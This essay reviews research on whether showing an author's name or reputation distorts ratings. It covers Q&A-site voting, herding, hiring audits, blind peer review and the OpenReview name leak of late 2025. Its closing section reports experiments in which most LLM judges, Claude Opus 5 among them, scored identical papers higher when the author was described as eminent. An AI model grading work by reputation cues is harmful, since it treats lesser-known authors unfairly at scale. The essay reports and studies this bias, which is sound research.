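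On the real site, a reader who gives an established woman extra credit may be correcting for past bias. In the experiment, giving that credit would be a mistake, because the researchers had swapped the names and the two groups had equally good records. Bohren and colleagues argue that the extra credit on the real site is still too small. In their model, established women get higher marks than men with similar reputations but lower marks than men whose past work was equally good.

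Some women may never reach the stage at which readers favour them. Among the site's users whose usernames an algorithm could classify by gender, it classified 21% of those with fewer than 100 points as female, compared with 13% of those with between 100 and 240 points. Biased voting could cause this drop, but so could differences in how often people post or when they joined.

The same problem arises outside websites whenever people judge a record that earlier judgments helped to create. For *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) sent fictitious job applications to car businesses. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names more often than those with distinctively Black names, by 13 percentage points among applicants with no experience but only 4 points among those with experience. However, experience raised the chance of a reply by 10 points, and the first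 round of hiring had given white applicants more opportunities to gain it.

The researchers combined these figures with data on vacancies and a survey of hiring managers, and found that about half of the racial disadvantage in the second round came from the difference in experience. A test that gave all applicants the same experience would have missed that half. Identical-content tests are limited in the same way, because they can show how readers respond to two reputations today but not whether the two authors had an equal chance to earn them.

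In another recent hiring study, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements in the United States. For management jobs, employers called back Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men 28% to 43% less often than otherwise identical white men. The researchers propose that discrimination increases as more of a hiring decision depends on subjective assessment. The proposed pattern resembles the contrast between questions and answers on the mathematics site.

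### Votes that follow votes

An early lead can also grow through herding, when voters follow a post's score without looking at the author's name. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated herding from the effect of quality on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, by randomly assigning an extra upvote or downvote at the start. The extra votes were therefore unrelated to a comment's text or author.

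A comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to get an upvote from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted some further downvotes, but even more people responded by voting the comment up.

The fake votes may have changed people's opinions, or they may have attracted voters who were already more generous. Taylor (2013) wrote in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the altered ratings brought in more voters, but the team found little evidence that these were a different type of person. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from a change of opinion.

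The researchers found herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology, general news or entertainment. Herding may therefore be weaker on a programming site than on a political forum. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, in which a random upvote raised a post's final rating by 11%.

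Herding and reputation can strengthen each other. Suppose Iris's name wins her one early upvote that Hugo doesn't get. The higher score attracts more votes, even from people who ignore names. The site adds all of these votes to her reputation, so her next post appears under a better-known name. The extra votes may also encourage her to write more. In an experiment in Jiang's *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (2025), one anonymous upvote made Stack Overflow users about 15% more likely to post another answer.

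Hiding names from some readers doesn't separate the two effects if those readers can still see the score. A site would also have to vary whether readers see the score. Bohren and colleagues partly avoided the problem by checking whether each question got any upvotes, because the first person to upvote a question has no earlier upvotes to follow.

### How people reach the top

In the earlier example, readers gave equal weight to the text and the author's reputation, so the gap between Iris's and Hugo's marks halved each time. If a text is so hard to judge that readers give it a weight of only 0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth each time, from 2 to 1.8 and then 1.62. Authors with a lead can therefore keep it longer by making contributions that are hard to judge.

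Smirnova, Reitzig and Sorenson (2022) argue in *Building Status in an Online Community* that people rise on Stack Overflow in much this way. They analysed nine years of posts by 30,418 users. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Gaining Status in an Online Community*, newcomers gained status mainly by asking questions, and their answers and comments did little to raise their status. Users in the middle ranks rose further by giving answers that others valued.

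Commenting helped only people who already had fairly high status. To judge a comment, a reader may need to follow the whole discussion and understand the advantages of several possible solutions. Comments by the highest-status people drew even more responses, which raised their status further. Asking questions did little for these people's status and may even have lowered it.

Smirnova and colleagues conclude that the community first rewards work it can evaluate easily, and later rewards work whose quality is ambiguous. Two online experiments gave results consistent with this. The Stack Overflow data alone can't establish it, because people who reach the top may also write more useful comments. A skilled programmer might gain recognition at each stage for good work, even if earlier recognition didn't influence readers.

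The study also complicates the experiment on Mathematics Stack Exchange. Smirnova and colleagues treat answers as harder to evaluate than questions, because judging whether a solution is useful takes time and expertise, while Bohren and colleagues treat them as easier, because an answer is either correct or not. Both could be right, since a mathematical answer can be clearly right or wrong and still take a lot of work to check. But if voters often upvote answers without checking them, low expectations of women should have lowered the marks for women's answers too. The lack of a gap on answers would then be weaker evidence that mistaken beliefs, rather than dislike, caused the gap on questions.

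## When does knowing the author make the collective judgment better?

Readers who can't fully check a text have good reason to consider its author's record. Showing reputation should therefore improve a site's ratings if reputation predicts quality and gives voters information they would otherwise miss.

### Points, publications and votes

MathOverflow is a site where people ask and answer research-level mathematics questions. Many users give their real names, so *Predicting the Perceived Quality of Online Mathematics Contributions from Users' Reputations* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2011) could compare the points users had earned on the site with the number of papers they had published. The study collected 953 questions and 1,213 answers from May 2010. It used each author's points from just before that month, so the points did not include votes on these posts.

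Users' points on the site and their publications predicted votes about equally well. For questions, the standardised coefficients were 0.26 for points and 0.22 for publications. For answers, both were 0.12. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.38, so points reflected more than people's standing in academic mathematics.

Together with two weaker measures, reputation accounted for about 40% of the variance in votes on questions and 7% in votes on answers. The 40% slightly overstates reputation's share, because one of the weaker measures came from the length and wording of the post itself. Tausczik and Pennebaker suggest that reputation mattered less for answers because people who answer are already accomplished. The median answerer had 233 points and the median asker 11. Among experts, a good answer may depend more on one clever idea than on a long record.

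But "quality" in this study means votes, and the site displayed each author's points next to their name. Tausczik and Pennebaker defend the measure by arguing that MathOverflow's voters are among the few people qualified to judge such posts. Qualified people also respond to names, though, as the reviewers of Vernon Smith's paper did. The correlations therefore combine selection with the reputation effect, and the researchers left separating the two to future work.

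Points can also come from activities that require little expertise. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) covers 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points. Most earned the majority of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% earned the majority by asking questions. One user had 38,202 points, 89% of them from a single question. An upvote on a question was worth 5 points then and is worth 10 now, so the share of users who rely on questions has probably grown.

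Points from answers can be misleading too. The median user got 12% of their points from a single answer, while 35% of answers earned none. Wang and colleagues propose a "v-index", the largest number v for which a user has posted v answers with at least v upvotes each. This would prevent one popular answer from making a user's reputation, but it still relies on votes. They had no separate test of what users knew, so they showed that points measure a mix of things, but not how badly they predict expertise. They also found that users with more points had earned a larger share of them from answers, up to about 40,000 points, so a very high score may be a better guide than a moderately high one.

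### Quality measured without votes

Computer security is a better test because an expert can tell whether code is safe without looking at its votes. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) checked 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code against fixed criteria, such as whether the code used a broken encryption method. It classed 45% of the answers as insecure.

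People who gave secure answers had more reputation points on average than people who gave insecure ones (18,654 against 14,678), but the two groups overlapped almost completely. If we picked one secure and one insecure answer at random, the secure answer would come from the person with more points about 53.5% of the time.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that users can't rely on reputation to find secure answers. That is fair advice about any single answer, but their figures suggest that users with the highest reputations give insecure answers less often. Of 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of the other answers. This difference is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives another count for trusted users, 26 insecure answers out of 72, and 72 answers are too few to establish it.

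Votes were no better as a guide to security. Insecure answers averaged a score of 14, and secure ones averaged 5. A few very popular answers probably produced that gap, since a rank-based test showed no difference. Code that skips a security check can make an error message go away, and people who wanted only that will upvote it. An author's reputation may be poor evidence that code is safe, even if it is decent evidence that the code runs.

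*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeats several older studies on newer data. Users who had posted insecure Python code had about the same reputation as those who hadn't, as in the original study. For C and C++, earlier researchers had found that users with higher reputations introduced fewer weaknesses, but the effect was extremely small in the newer data. The Python studies detected insecure code by searching for functions that programmers often misuse, a crude method whose errors can hide a real link between reputation and security. When the researchers tried a different detection tool on newer posts, only 11% of the posts it flagged were insecure, compared with the 91% its developers had reported.

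Researchers can compare reviewers' ratings of scientific papers with what later happens to the work. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports an experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two randomly chosen reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Reviewers read only a short description and a two-page summary, not the full paper, so they might have learned a lot from the names.

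The two sets of scores were equally good at predicting citations five years later. A paper that ranked 10 percentile points higher in either set ranked about 2.6 percentile points higher in citations. Famous authors may attract extra citations for the same work, which should have given the reviewers who saw names an advantage, but their scores were no better at predicting citations.

Some facts about the authors did predict citations. Papers from the top 20 institutions averaged 33 citations, and papers from lower-ranked ones averaged 20. Students' papers averaged 23 and other papers 28, but that difference could be due to chance, and students' papers were at least as likely to be published. Reviewers who saw names still scored students' papers 0.53 points lower than other papers on a ten-point scale, while reviewers who didn't see names scored them 0.18 points lower. In a second experiment,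 Uchida asked reviewers for their predictions. Reviewers' mistaken beliefs about the quality of students' papers explained some of the gap, but other considerations explained more, especially how good a talk they expected the author to give.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a similar result for 530 submissions to an academic conference. Ratings made with authors' names visible predicted later publication about as well as ratings made without them. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reviewers' preferences for certain kinds of author were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

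### Counting the author's record once

Even an accurate reputation can make a group's verdict worse. Suppose everyone knows that Vera's answers are worth 7 on average. Individual answers vary around 7 with a variance of 1, which means that their average squared distance from 7 is 1. Each voter's impression of an answer is right on average but has an error, also with a variance of 1, that is unrelated to other voters' errors. This is an illustration rather than a forecast for any site, since real voters mostly choose between up, down and nothing.

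If voters see Vera's name, each should give equal weight to the impression and to the prior of 7. The average of N such marks is:

average mark = ½ × 7 + ½ × average impression

Half of the distance between 7 and the answer's true quality stays in this average, which adds ¼ × 1 to the expected squared error. Half of the average reading error stays too, and adds ¼ × 1/N. If the name is hidden and voters report their impressions directly, only the reading error remains. The platform could also hide the name from voters and add the 7 itself, as if it were one more vote. The expected squared errors are:

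names shown: 0.25 + 0.25/N

names hidden: 1/N

names hidden, platform adds the prior once: 1/(N + 1)

| Voters | Names shown | Names hidden | Platform adds the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Showing the author's name helps when there are one or two voters, makes no difference with three, and hurts with more. Adding the prior once is never worse than showing the name or hiding it.

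Suppose Vera has a bad day and posts an answer worth 5. A thousand voters who see her name will give it about 6 on average, and another thousand won't change that. Their reading errors cancel because some are too high and others too low, but the 7 from Vera's record doesn't cancel because they all used it. Each voter was right to use it, since it halves the expected squared error of a single mark, but together they counted her record a thousand times. If the platform counts it once, the result is (7 + 1,000 × 5) ÷ 1,001, or almost exactly 5.

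A platform that showed names could try to correct the ratings afterwards, but it would need to know how much weight each voter gave the name.

The tie at three voters depends on the two variances being equal. In general it comes at:

N = 2 + (variance of reading errors ÷ variance of the author's quality)

If a text is so hard to judge that readers' typical errors are twice as large as the typical variation in the author's work, the ratio is 4 and the tie moves to six voters. Names are therefore most useful for difficult texts with few readers. Questions on MathOverflow received 3.74 votes on average, close to the tie. Uchida's experiment had two reviewers in each group, few enough for names to help under these assumptions. The names didn't help, perhaps because the reviewers learned little from them or misused them.

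Adding the prior once still favors authors with better records, but the advantage shrinks as votes arrive. Suppose Vera, whose answers are worth 7 on average, and Tom, whose answers are worth 5, post the same text, worth 6. Voters who see the names will give Vera's copy 6.5 and Tom's 5.5 on average, however many people vote. If the platform instead hides the names and counts each author's prior as one extra vote, the expected scores are 6.25 and 5.75 after three votes, and 6.01 and 5.99 after 99.

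A shared prior also makes voters agree more, which can be mistaken for accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more after ICLR began hiding names, and described this as a loss of reliability. Hiding names would also increase disagreement in the illustration, because voters who see a name give only half weight to their own impression, and therefore to its error. In Uchida's experiment, however, hiding names had no significant effect on disagreement.

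### When voters make the same mistakes

The advantage of hiding names depends on voters making different errors. One Quora user told Paul and colleagues about a question on whether real bombs have digital countdowns like those in films, which was answered by someone who had served on a bomb squad in Singapore. The author's job is most of the evidence for that answer. Most readers know about bombs only from films, so they would tend to be wrong in the same direction, and more votes from them wouldn't help.

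We can add this to the illustration by supposing that a share c of each voter's error variance is common to everyone. The expected squared error with hidden names becomes:

c + (1 − c)/N

The error with names hidden never falls below c. With names shown, the error is 0.25 plus a quarter of the hidden-name error. If c is more than a third, showing names therefore gives a smaller error for any number of voters. The error is still lowest when the platform adds the prior centrally, provided it knows that the votes share an error and gives the prior more weight.

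Knowing the publisher may help a crowd judge news from headlines. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of articles after reading only the headline and opening. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. The researchers compared the ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers who had investigated each of the 207 articles.

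Seeing the publisher raised the correlation between the crowd's ratings and the fact-checkers' by 0.03 to 0.06, but the difference was statistically significant only for crowds of at least 24. With 26 people per article, the crowd rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue or doubtful one 86% of the time when it saw the publisher and 83% when it didn't. Larger crowds did hardly any better, which could be because their members made the same errors or because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other.

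This is some of the better evidence for showing a source to a crowd, but the gain is small. The fact-checkers did their research online and presumably knew who had published each article, so some of the extra agreement may come from shared opinions of publishers. Allen and colleagues note that other recent studies found little effect from naming the publisher. They suggest naming it helps mainly when a headline looks implausible but comes from a trusted outlet, or looks plausible but comes from a distrusted one.

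### Herding, lost voters and wrong priors

Hiding names helps much less if voters can see one another's votes. If everyone copies the first voter, a thousand votes contain no more information than one. The expected squared error is then 1, four times what it would be if the same thousand people saw the name and judged independently.

Estimize is a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that users who looked at others' forecasts made more accurate forecasts themselves but made the average less accurate. The researchers then worked with the site to hide others' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own, which they could then revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate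 for two and equally accurate for one.

Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. According to Mendoza College of Business, where Da works, the blind average beat Wall Street's forecast 64% of the time. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports a figure of nearly 57% when users could see other people's estimates. The experiment hid both forecasts and forecasters' names, so it can't isolate the effect of names. But Da and Huang found that users relied less on their own information after seeing forecasts by influential members, who were no more accurate than anyone else.

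Fewer people may vote when names are hidden. In the illustration, four independent voters who can't see the name still do better than any number who all rely on the author's record, because four are enough to bring the error down to 0.25, and the error with names shown never falls below that. But a post that nobody opens gets no votes, and readers often use names to decide what to open.

The prior may also be wrong. Suppose everyone believes that Vera's answers average 7 when they really average 5. With ten voters who see her name, this mistake raises the expected squared error from 0.28 to 1.28. If her name is hidden and nobody adds a prior, the error stays at 0.10. If the platform adds the mistaken 7 once, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.12, which is slightly worse than adding no prior, but the harm shrinks as more people vote.

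An expectation based on an author's points can easily be wrong about a particular post. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) looks at questions that drew links to Android's official reference pages. The people asking them had a median of 1,063.5 points, compared with 86 for other questions in the sample. Many of the high scorers were experts in something else, often Apple's iOS, and were new to Android. Some points are also obtained fraudulently, and *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) examines how users do this and how to detect it.

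Even points given honestly for work on the relevant subject may include extra credit for the author's name. A platform that adds an author's record to a work's score would therefore need to calculate that record from votes cast while the author's name was hidden.

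## What does hiding names cost, and does it work?

Hiding names from voters could make ratings more accurate, but it may also discourage authors, many of whom write partly for credit. It only works if voters can't guess who wrote a post.

### Why authors want their names on their work

People who write for a website without pay often want others to think well of them, a desire economists call image motivation. This motivation depends on readers knowing who wrote what. Showing names could therefore improve posts, because people may take more care when they can get credit for good work or be embarrassed by bad work. It could also reduce the number of posts, because people may keep quiet when they aren't sure of themselves.

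Credit can also have practical value. In *Does Identity Disclosure Help or Hurt User Content Generation?*, Pu, Chen and colleagues cite research by Hann and colleagues (2013), which found that a better rank in an open-source software community was associated with 18% higher wages.

People don't readily admit to wanting credit. *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2012) surveyed 401 MathOverflow users about why they took part. Building a reputation ranked last of seven reasons, averaging 1.51, compared with 2.30 for helping others and 3.01 for getting information. Yet 82% said they used their real names, and one hoped a potential employer would notice.

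Their behaviour suggests that reputation mattered more than they said. Of seven kinds of feedback on an answer, its score best predicted whether the author would write more. People whose first answer received a downvote had about half the odds of posting another, after accounting for the other feedback. These are only correlations, and someone who knows a topic well may both score highly and have more to say. A high score may also please authors because it confirms that they were useful, regardless of its effect on their reputation.

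The randomised experiment on Stack Overflow provides stronger evidence that feedback keeps people contributing. In 2022, Wachs and colleagues gave some new questions one anonymous upvote, gave others two, and left the rest alone. Within four weeks, 27.1% of people who got no extra upvote asked another question and 16.3% answered someone else's, compared with 28.8% and 18.4% of those who got one or two. That is about one additional person answering for every 48 who got extra upvotes.

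A second upvote had no detectable benefit beyond the first. After twelve weeks the effect on asking questions had faded, but the effect on answering them was still significant. Part of the effect on answering came from visibility, because upvoted questions were more likely to get an answer, and people who had received help seem to have become more willing to give it. Nearly a third of the selected questions dropped out of the study, most often because they were deleted, and slightly more dropped out of the group without extra upvotes. The effects remained in a check that assumed the worst about the missing cases.

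This experiment changed the feedback people received but left their names visible. A site that hides authors' names from voters can still show authors their votes and points, so they would keep this reward. If voters currently rate newcomers lower because of their low reputation, hiding names might also bring the reward to more newcomers. Since a second upvote had no further effect, moving a vote from a popular question to one with no votes could increase participation overall.

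### A company that showed names in one section

Pu and colleagues studied an online community for the marketing staff of a consumer-goods company in China. Staff could review case studies in one section and answer colleagues' questions in another. Each review or answer earned one point, whatever its quality, and all users could see everyone's total for the year. Both sections were anonymous at first. In January 2014, the company began showing names beside reviews but kept answers anonymous. The researchers compared posts by the same 591 people in 2013 and 2014.

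| Change after January 2014 | Reviews (names shown) | Answers (still anonymous) | Both sections together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per person | −23% | +83% | +124% |
| Average length | +11% | −14% | −5% |

These percentages are approximate conversions from a logarithmic model. For example, the coefficient for the number of answers is 0.604, and e^0.604 − 1 ≈ 83%.

People wrote fewer but longer reviews once their names appeared beside them. They wrote more answers in the anonymous section, but these were shorter and less relevant to the question, and got fewer likes on average. Pu and colleagues conclude that people moved their low-effort posts to the anonymous section, where they could still earn points without embarrassing themselves.

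People writing answers instead of reviews can explain only a little of the rise in answers, though. Over the two years, people wrote an average of 2.5 reviews and 30 answers a month, so the 23% fall in reviews is less than one review a month, while the 83% rise in answers is more than ten answers. The question section may have been growing for other reasons. Because the change could affect behaviour in both sections, the researchers could compare them only with the year before, not with an unaffected part of the site.

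The estimated size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. The increase in answers shrinks to 51% when the model includes how many questions each person asked. The estimate for both sections together is larger than the estimate for either one alone, probably because the models control for different things. Even the drop in likes is ambiguous, because more answers may have been competing for the same readers.

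The points probably made matters worse, since a careless answer earned as many as a good one. People have less reason to post careless answers on a site that awards points for upvotes.

In *Anonymity and self-expression in online rating systems*, Hoyer and van Straaten (2022) ran an experiment on how anonymity affects the people who give customer ratings. Participants gave significantly fewer ratings when they were anonymous. Anonymity made no difference to altruistic participants, so the drop came from the others, who seem to have rated partly to express themselves. When participants had pseudonyms, the gap between altruists and others disappeared.

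### Voter-only hiding, pseudonyms and full anonymity

People often use "anonymous" for three arrangements that have different costs.

| Design | What voters see | Credit the author keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden from voters only | No name while voting | Points, and public credit for the work later | Voters can't use the author's record |
| Stable pseudonym | The same invented name on all of a person's posts | A reputation on the site, but usually not elsewhere | The reputation can still sway voters |
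| Full anonymity | No lasting name | None | Authors have less reason to contribute and no reputation to lose |

A site that hides names only from voters can still keep track of who wrote each post and give the author credit. The disadvantages are mainly for readers, who can't use the author's record to judge a post or decide what to open. Discussions may also be hard to follow if nobody can tell whether two comments come from the same person.

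Double-blind review is a version of this design, because accepted papers appear under their authors' names. An added drawback is that conflicts of interest are harder to spot, since reviewers may not realise that a paper is by a close colleague. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the people who ran three computer science conferences found the extra work manageable. One of them emailed reviewers lists of authors with whom they might have a conflict, mixed with randomly chosen names, and asked them to mark the real conflicts. But Le Goues, Brun and colleagues ran these conferences themselves and already supported double-blind review.

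A stable pseudonym hides a person's employer, prizes and fame, but it doesn't remove the effect of reputation earned on the site. If Vera called herself "quartz" and quartz had 40,000 points, voters could defer to quartz as they had to Vera. Full anonymity would remove that effect, but would also let someone who posts abuse or bad advice start again with a clean record.

The Chinese company's question section never showed names on answers, but authors still collected points in public. This doesn't exactly match any of these designs, so we can't infer much from it about what would happen if a site hid names only during voting.

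Evidence on pseudonyms comes from the Huffington Post, a news site that changed its rules for commenters twice. At first people could comment under any name and easily open new accounts. From December 2013 new users had to verify their accounts through Facebook but could still use a pseudonym. From June 2014 comments carried people's Facebook names and could appear on their Facebook pages. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, collected over 45 million comments from before and after these changes.

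The researchers scored the complexity of each comment's language by counting long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps". Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, scores rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, an earlier study found a difference of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Among a smaller group of 8,805 people the researchers could follow, scores fell after the switch to Facebook names.

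A comment can contain "because" and still give a bad reason, so these scores are at best a rough guide to quality. The second change also moved the discussion onto Facebook's software and made comments visible to the commenters' friends and relatives, so real names may not have caused the fall. Still, nothing in the results suggests that real names work better than stable pseudonyms.

### How often reviewers guess the author

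Hiding names is pointless if everyone can guess them. In 2016, three conferences on software engineering and programming languages, ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI, asked reviewers to guess who wrote each paper if they thought they knew. Le Goues and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it included at least one author.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
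| Share of guesses that were correct | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

Reviewers thus made no correct guess in 74% to 90% of reviews. But each paper had several reviewers, so at OOPSLA half of the papers had at least one who correctly guessed an author. PLDI papers had four reviews on average. If every review had the same independent 19.1% chance of a correct guess, the share of papers with at least one would be:

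1 − (1 − 0.191)⁴ = 57%

The actual share was 44%, so correct guesses were concentrated on certain papers. Most papers were hard to identify, and a minority were easy.

Reviewers at ITCS 2023, a more recent conference where authors could post their papers online and give talks about them, more often knew who had written a paper. Shah asked them the same kind of question. In the 451 reviews he analysed, they said they knew the authors in 24%, had a reasonable guess in 19% and had no idea in 56%.

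At PLDI, the acceptance rate was 22% for papers whose authors a reviewer guessed correctly, 25% for papers that drew only wrong guesses, and 7% for papers that drew none. Correct recognition may not explain the higher rates, since papers with only wrong guesses did at least as well. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to guess when they liked a paper, because they associated good work with researchers they knew. Wrongly believing that a paper was by someone famous may also have improved their verdict. At ASE, acceptance rates were about the same whether or not anyone guessed.

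### How reviewers find out

The most common clue to authors' identities at ASE was the paper's topic, which reviewers mentioned 75 times. They mentioned references to the authors' earlier work, data or code 31 times, and having already read or reviewed a draft 21 times. Three had seen a talk. Clear instructions can help authors remove references that identify them, but can't disguise the topic. One MathOverflow user told Tausczik and Pennebaker that a pseudonym would be useless because only one or two people worked in the same research areas.

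When a paper has been posted as a preprint, reviewers can look up who wrote it instead of guessing. According to Shah, over a third of reviewers at two leading conferences said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Many such searches would succeed, since 38% of the ICLR 2026 papers that Zhao and colleagues followed to a decision had been public before review began.

Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that preprints had helped well-known authors at ICLR, using about 5,000 papers from 2019 and 2020. ICLR accepted papers by the best-known authors more often if they were public before the reviews came out, and papers by the least-known authors less often. Less confident reviewers gave higher scores to well-known authors' public papers than to those authors' other papers, but this difference was not statistically significant among the most confident reviewers.

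We would expect this if preprints revealed names and unsure reviewers relied on them. But well-known authors may also post their strongest papers early, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues make no causal claim. The evidence is fairly weak too. For the least-known authors, the p-value was 0.02 or 0.09 depending on how the researchers measured reputation, and they used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily. The five-year study by Zhang and colleagues found no such contrast.

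Writing style is another clue, and an author's regular readers may recognise it. Shah also cites several machine-learning programs that predict a paper's authors from its content. AI agents can now search the web and compare a manuscript's topic, references and wording with published work. Reviewers can therefore probably identify an author with less effort than in 2016, and the guess rates from that year may be too low for today.

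### The OpenReview fault of November 2025

A technical fault can expose names that nobody could have guessed. Many AI conferences manage their reviewing through a website called OpenReview. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug that let people see the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but someone had already collected the details of over 10,000 ICLR papers, which soon circulated online. ICLR later reported that the bug had existed for about three weeks. It also affected other conferences, including ACL, KDD and ICML.

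Most of the reported harm came from exposing the reviewers. One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and ICLR received reports of authors and reviewers trying to collude. ICLR stopped the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion. The flaw that exposed the names dated from the start of the discussion, so the leak could not have affected the restored scores.

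ICLR found that its decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. That is reassuring about the process as a whole, but the leak could still have helped or hurt particular authors. ACL, which runs leading conferences on language technology, warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked names could have their papers rejected and be banned for several years. NeurIPS gave a similar warning in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*.

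Any site that hides names only from voters runs this risk, because it must keep a private record of who wrote each post to award points. But not every breach reveals identities. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) describes an attack on another review system seven weeks later. The attacker downloaded about 500 papers but could not see the system's records of who had written or reviewed them.

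### When some readers recognise the author

Hiding names can reduce the reputation effect even when some readers know who wrote a text. Suppose again that a text leaves an impression of 6 out of 10, and that readers expect 7 from a known author and 5 from an unknown one. They weight the impression and the expectation equally. Half the texts come from known authors. When names are hidden, some readers still recognise the known authors, but nobody recognises the unknown ones.

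A reader who doesn't recognise the author has a reason to suspect that the author is unknown. If half of readers recognise known authors, then out of 100 readings, 25 will be of a known author whom the reader recognises, 25 of a known author whom the reader doesn't recognise, and 50 of an unknown author. Only a third of the 75 unrecognised readings involve a known author, so the sensible expectation is:

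⅓ × 7 + ⅔ × 5 = 5.67

The unrecognised text then gets the average of 6 and 5.67, which is 5.83. The same calculation for other recognition rates gives:

| Readers who recognise the known author | Unknown author's mark | Known author's average mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 5.94 | 6.06 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 5.83 | 6.17 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 5.67 | 6.33 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 5.50 | 6.50 | 1.00 |

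Hiding the names still removes almost nine-tenths of the gap if a fifth of readers recognise known authors, and two-thirds if half do. Readers who don't consider why they failed to recognise an author would give every unrecognised text a 6, which would shrink the gap further.

The recognition rates at the 2016 conferences, between 10% and 26% of reviews, are averages over all authors. Reviewers probably recognise famous authors more often, so the gap between a famous author and an unknown one may be closer to the lower rows of the table. But a guess is weaker evidence than a printed name. About a quarter of guesses at ASE and PLDI were wrong, and several times in committee meetings a member said they had been sure that a colleague had written a paper but had then found out otherwise.

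Recognition also depends on the reader's expertise. At PLDI, reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed its authors in 34% of their reviews, compared with 20% for those who called themselves informed outsiders. Hiding names is therefore likely to do least to prevent favouritism between people who already know each other's work.

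## Do AI evaluators also favour known authors?

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI models gave the same text a higher mark when the prompt described its author or their institution as eminent. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and some identity cues raise the mark for one text and lower it for another.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, used to score or compare texts. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each paper's first round of review at the AI conference AAAI 2026 included one LLM-written review alongside two human ones. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that leading economics journals now use an AI tool, Refine.ink, to check papers before publication. AI search tools also choose which papers to recommend to researchers. If a conference uses one model for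 every paper, the model's bias affects every author, whereas human reviewers' biases differ and partly cancel out.

LLM judges are easier to test than people. A reviewer who has read a paper under one name can't judge it as if for the first time under another, which is why the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper needed hundreds of reviewers. A model that keeps no memory between requests can score the same text thousands of times with only the name changed, so researchers can measure the name's effect on each text as well as the average effect.

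### Scores for scientific papers

For the AI half of their study, Zhao and colleagues took 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had five models rate four versions of each. One version had no author line. The others described the author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", as a mid-career researcher, or as "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations".

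Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the highest description than with the lowest, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such increase, so a capable LLM judge doesn't necessarily favour eminent authors.

The rating gap between the high and low descriptions shrank only slightly when the models were given more of the paper. Averaged over the five models, it was 0.39 points with only the abstract, 0.32 with the introduction added, and 0.32 with the full main text. If the models used reputation only to estimate what they couldn't judge from the text, the gap should have shrunk more. Perhaps the extra pages gave the models little information about quality, or perhaps the description affected the rating in some other way.

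The size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate test of three versions of the reviewing instructions, it was only 0.18 to 0.21 points. One combination of text and instructions appeared in both tests, and its gap was 0.32 points in the first and about 0.2 in the second.

The models' marks also vary less than people's. Papers that human reviewers rated 2.7 on average got between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that humans rated 6.4 got between 5.7 and 6.5. The gap between these weak and strong papers was therefore at most 2.2 points for any model, compared with 3.7 for humans. When marks are this close together, an extra half point can move a paper a long way up a ranking.

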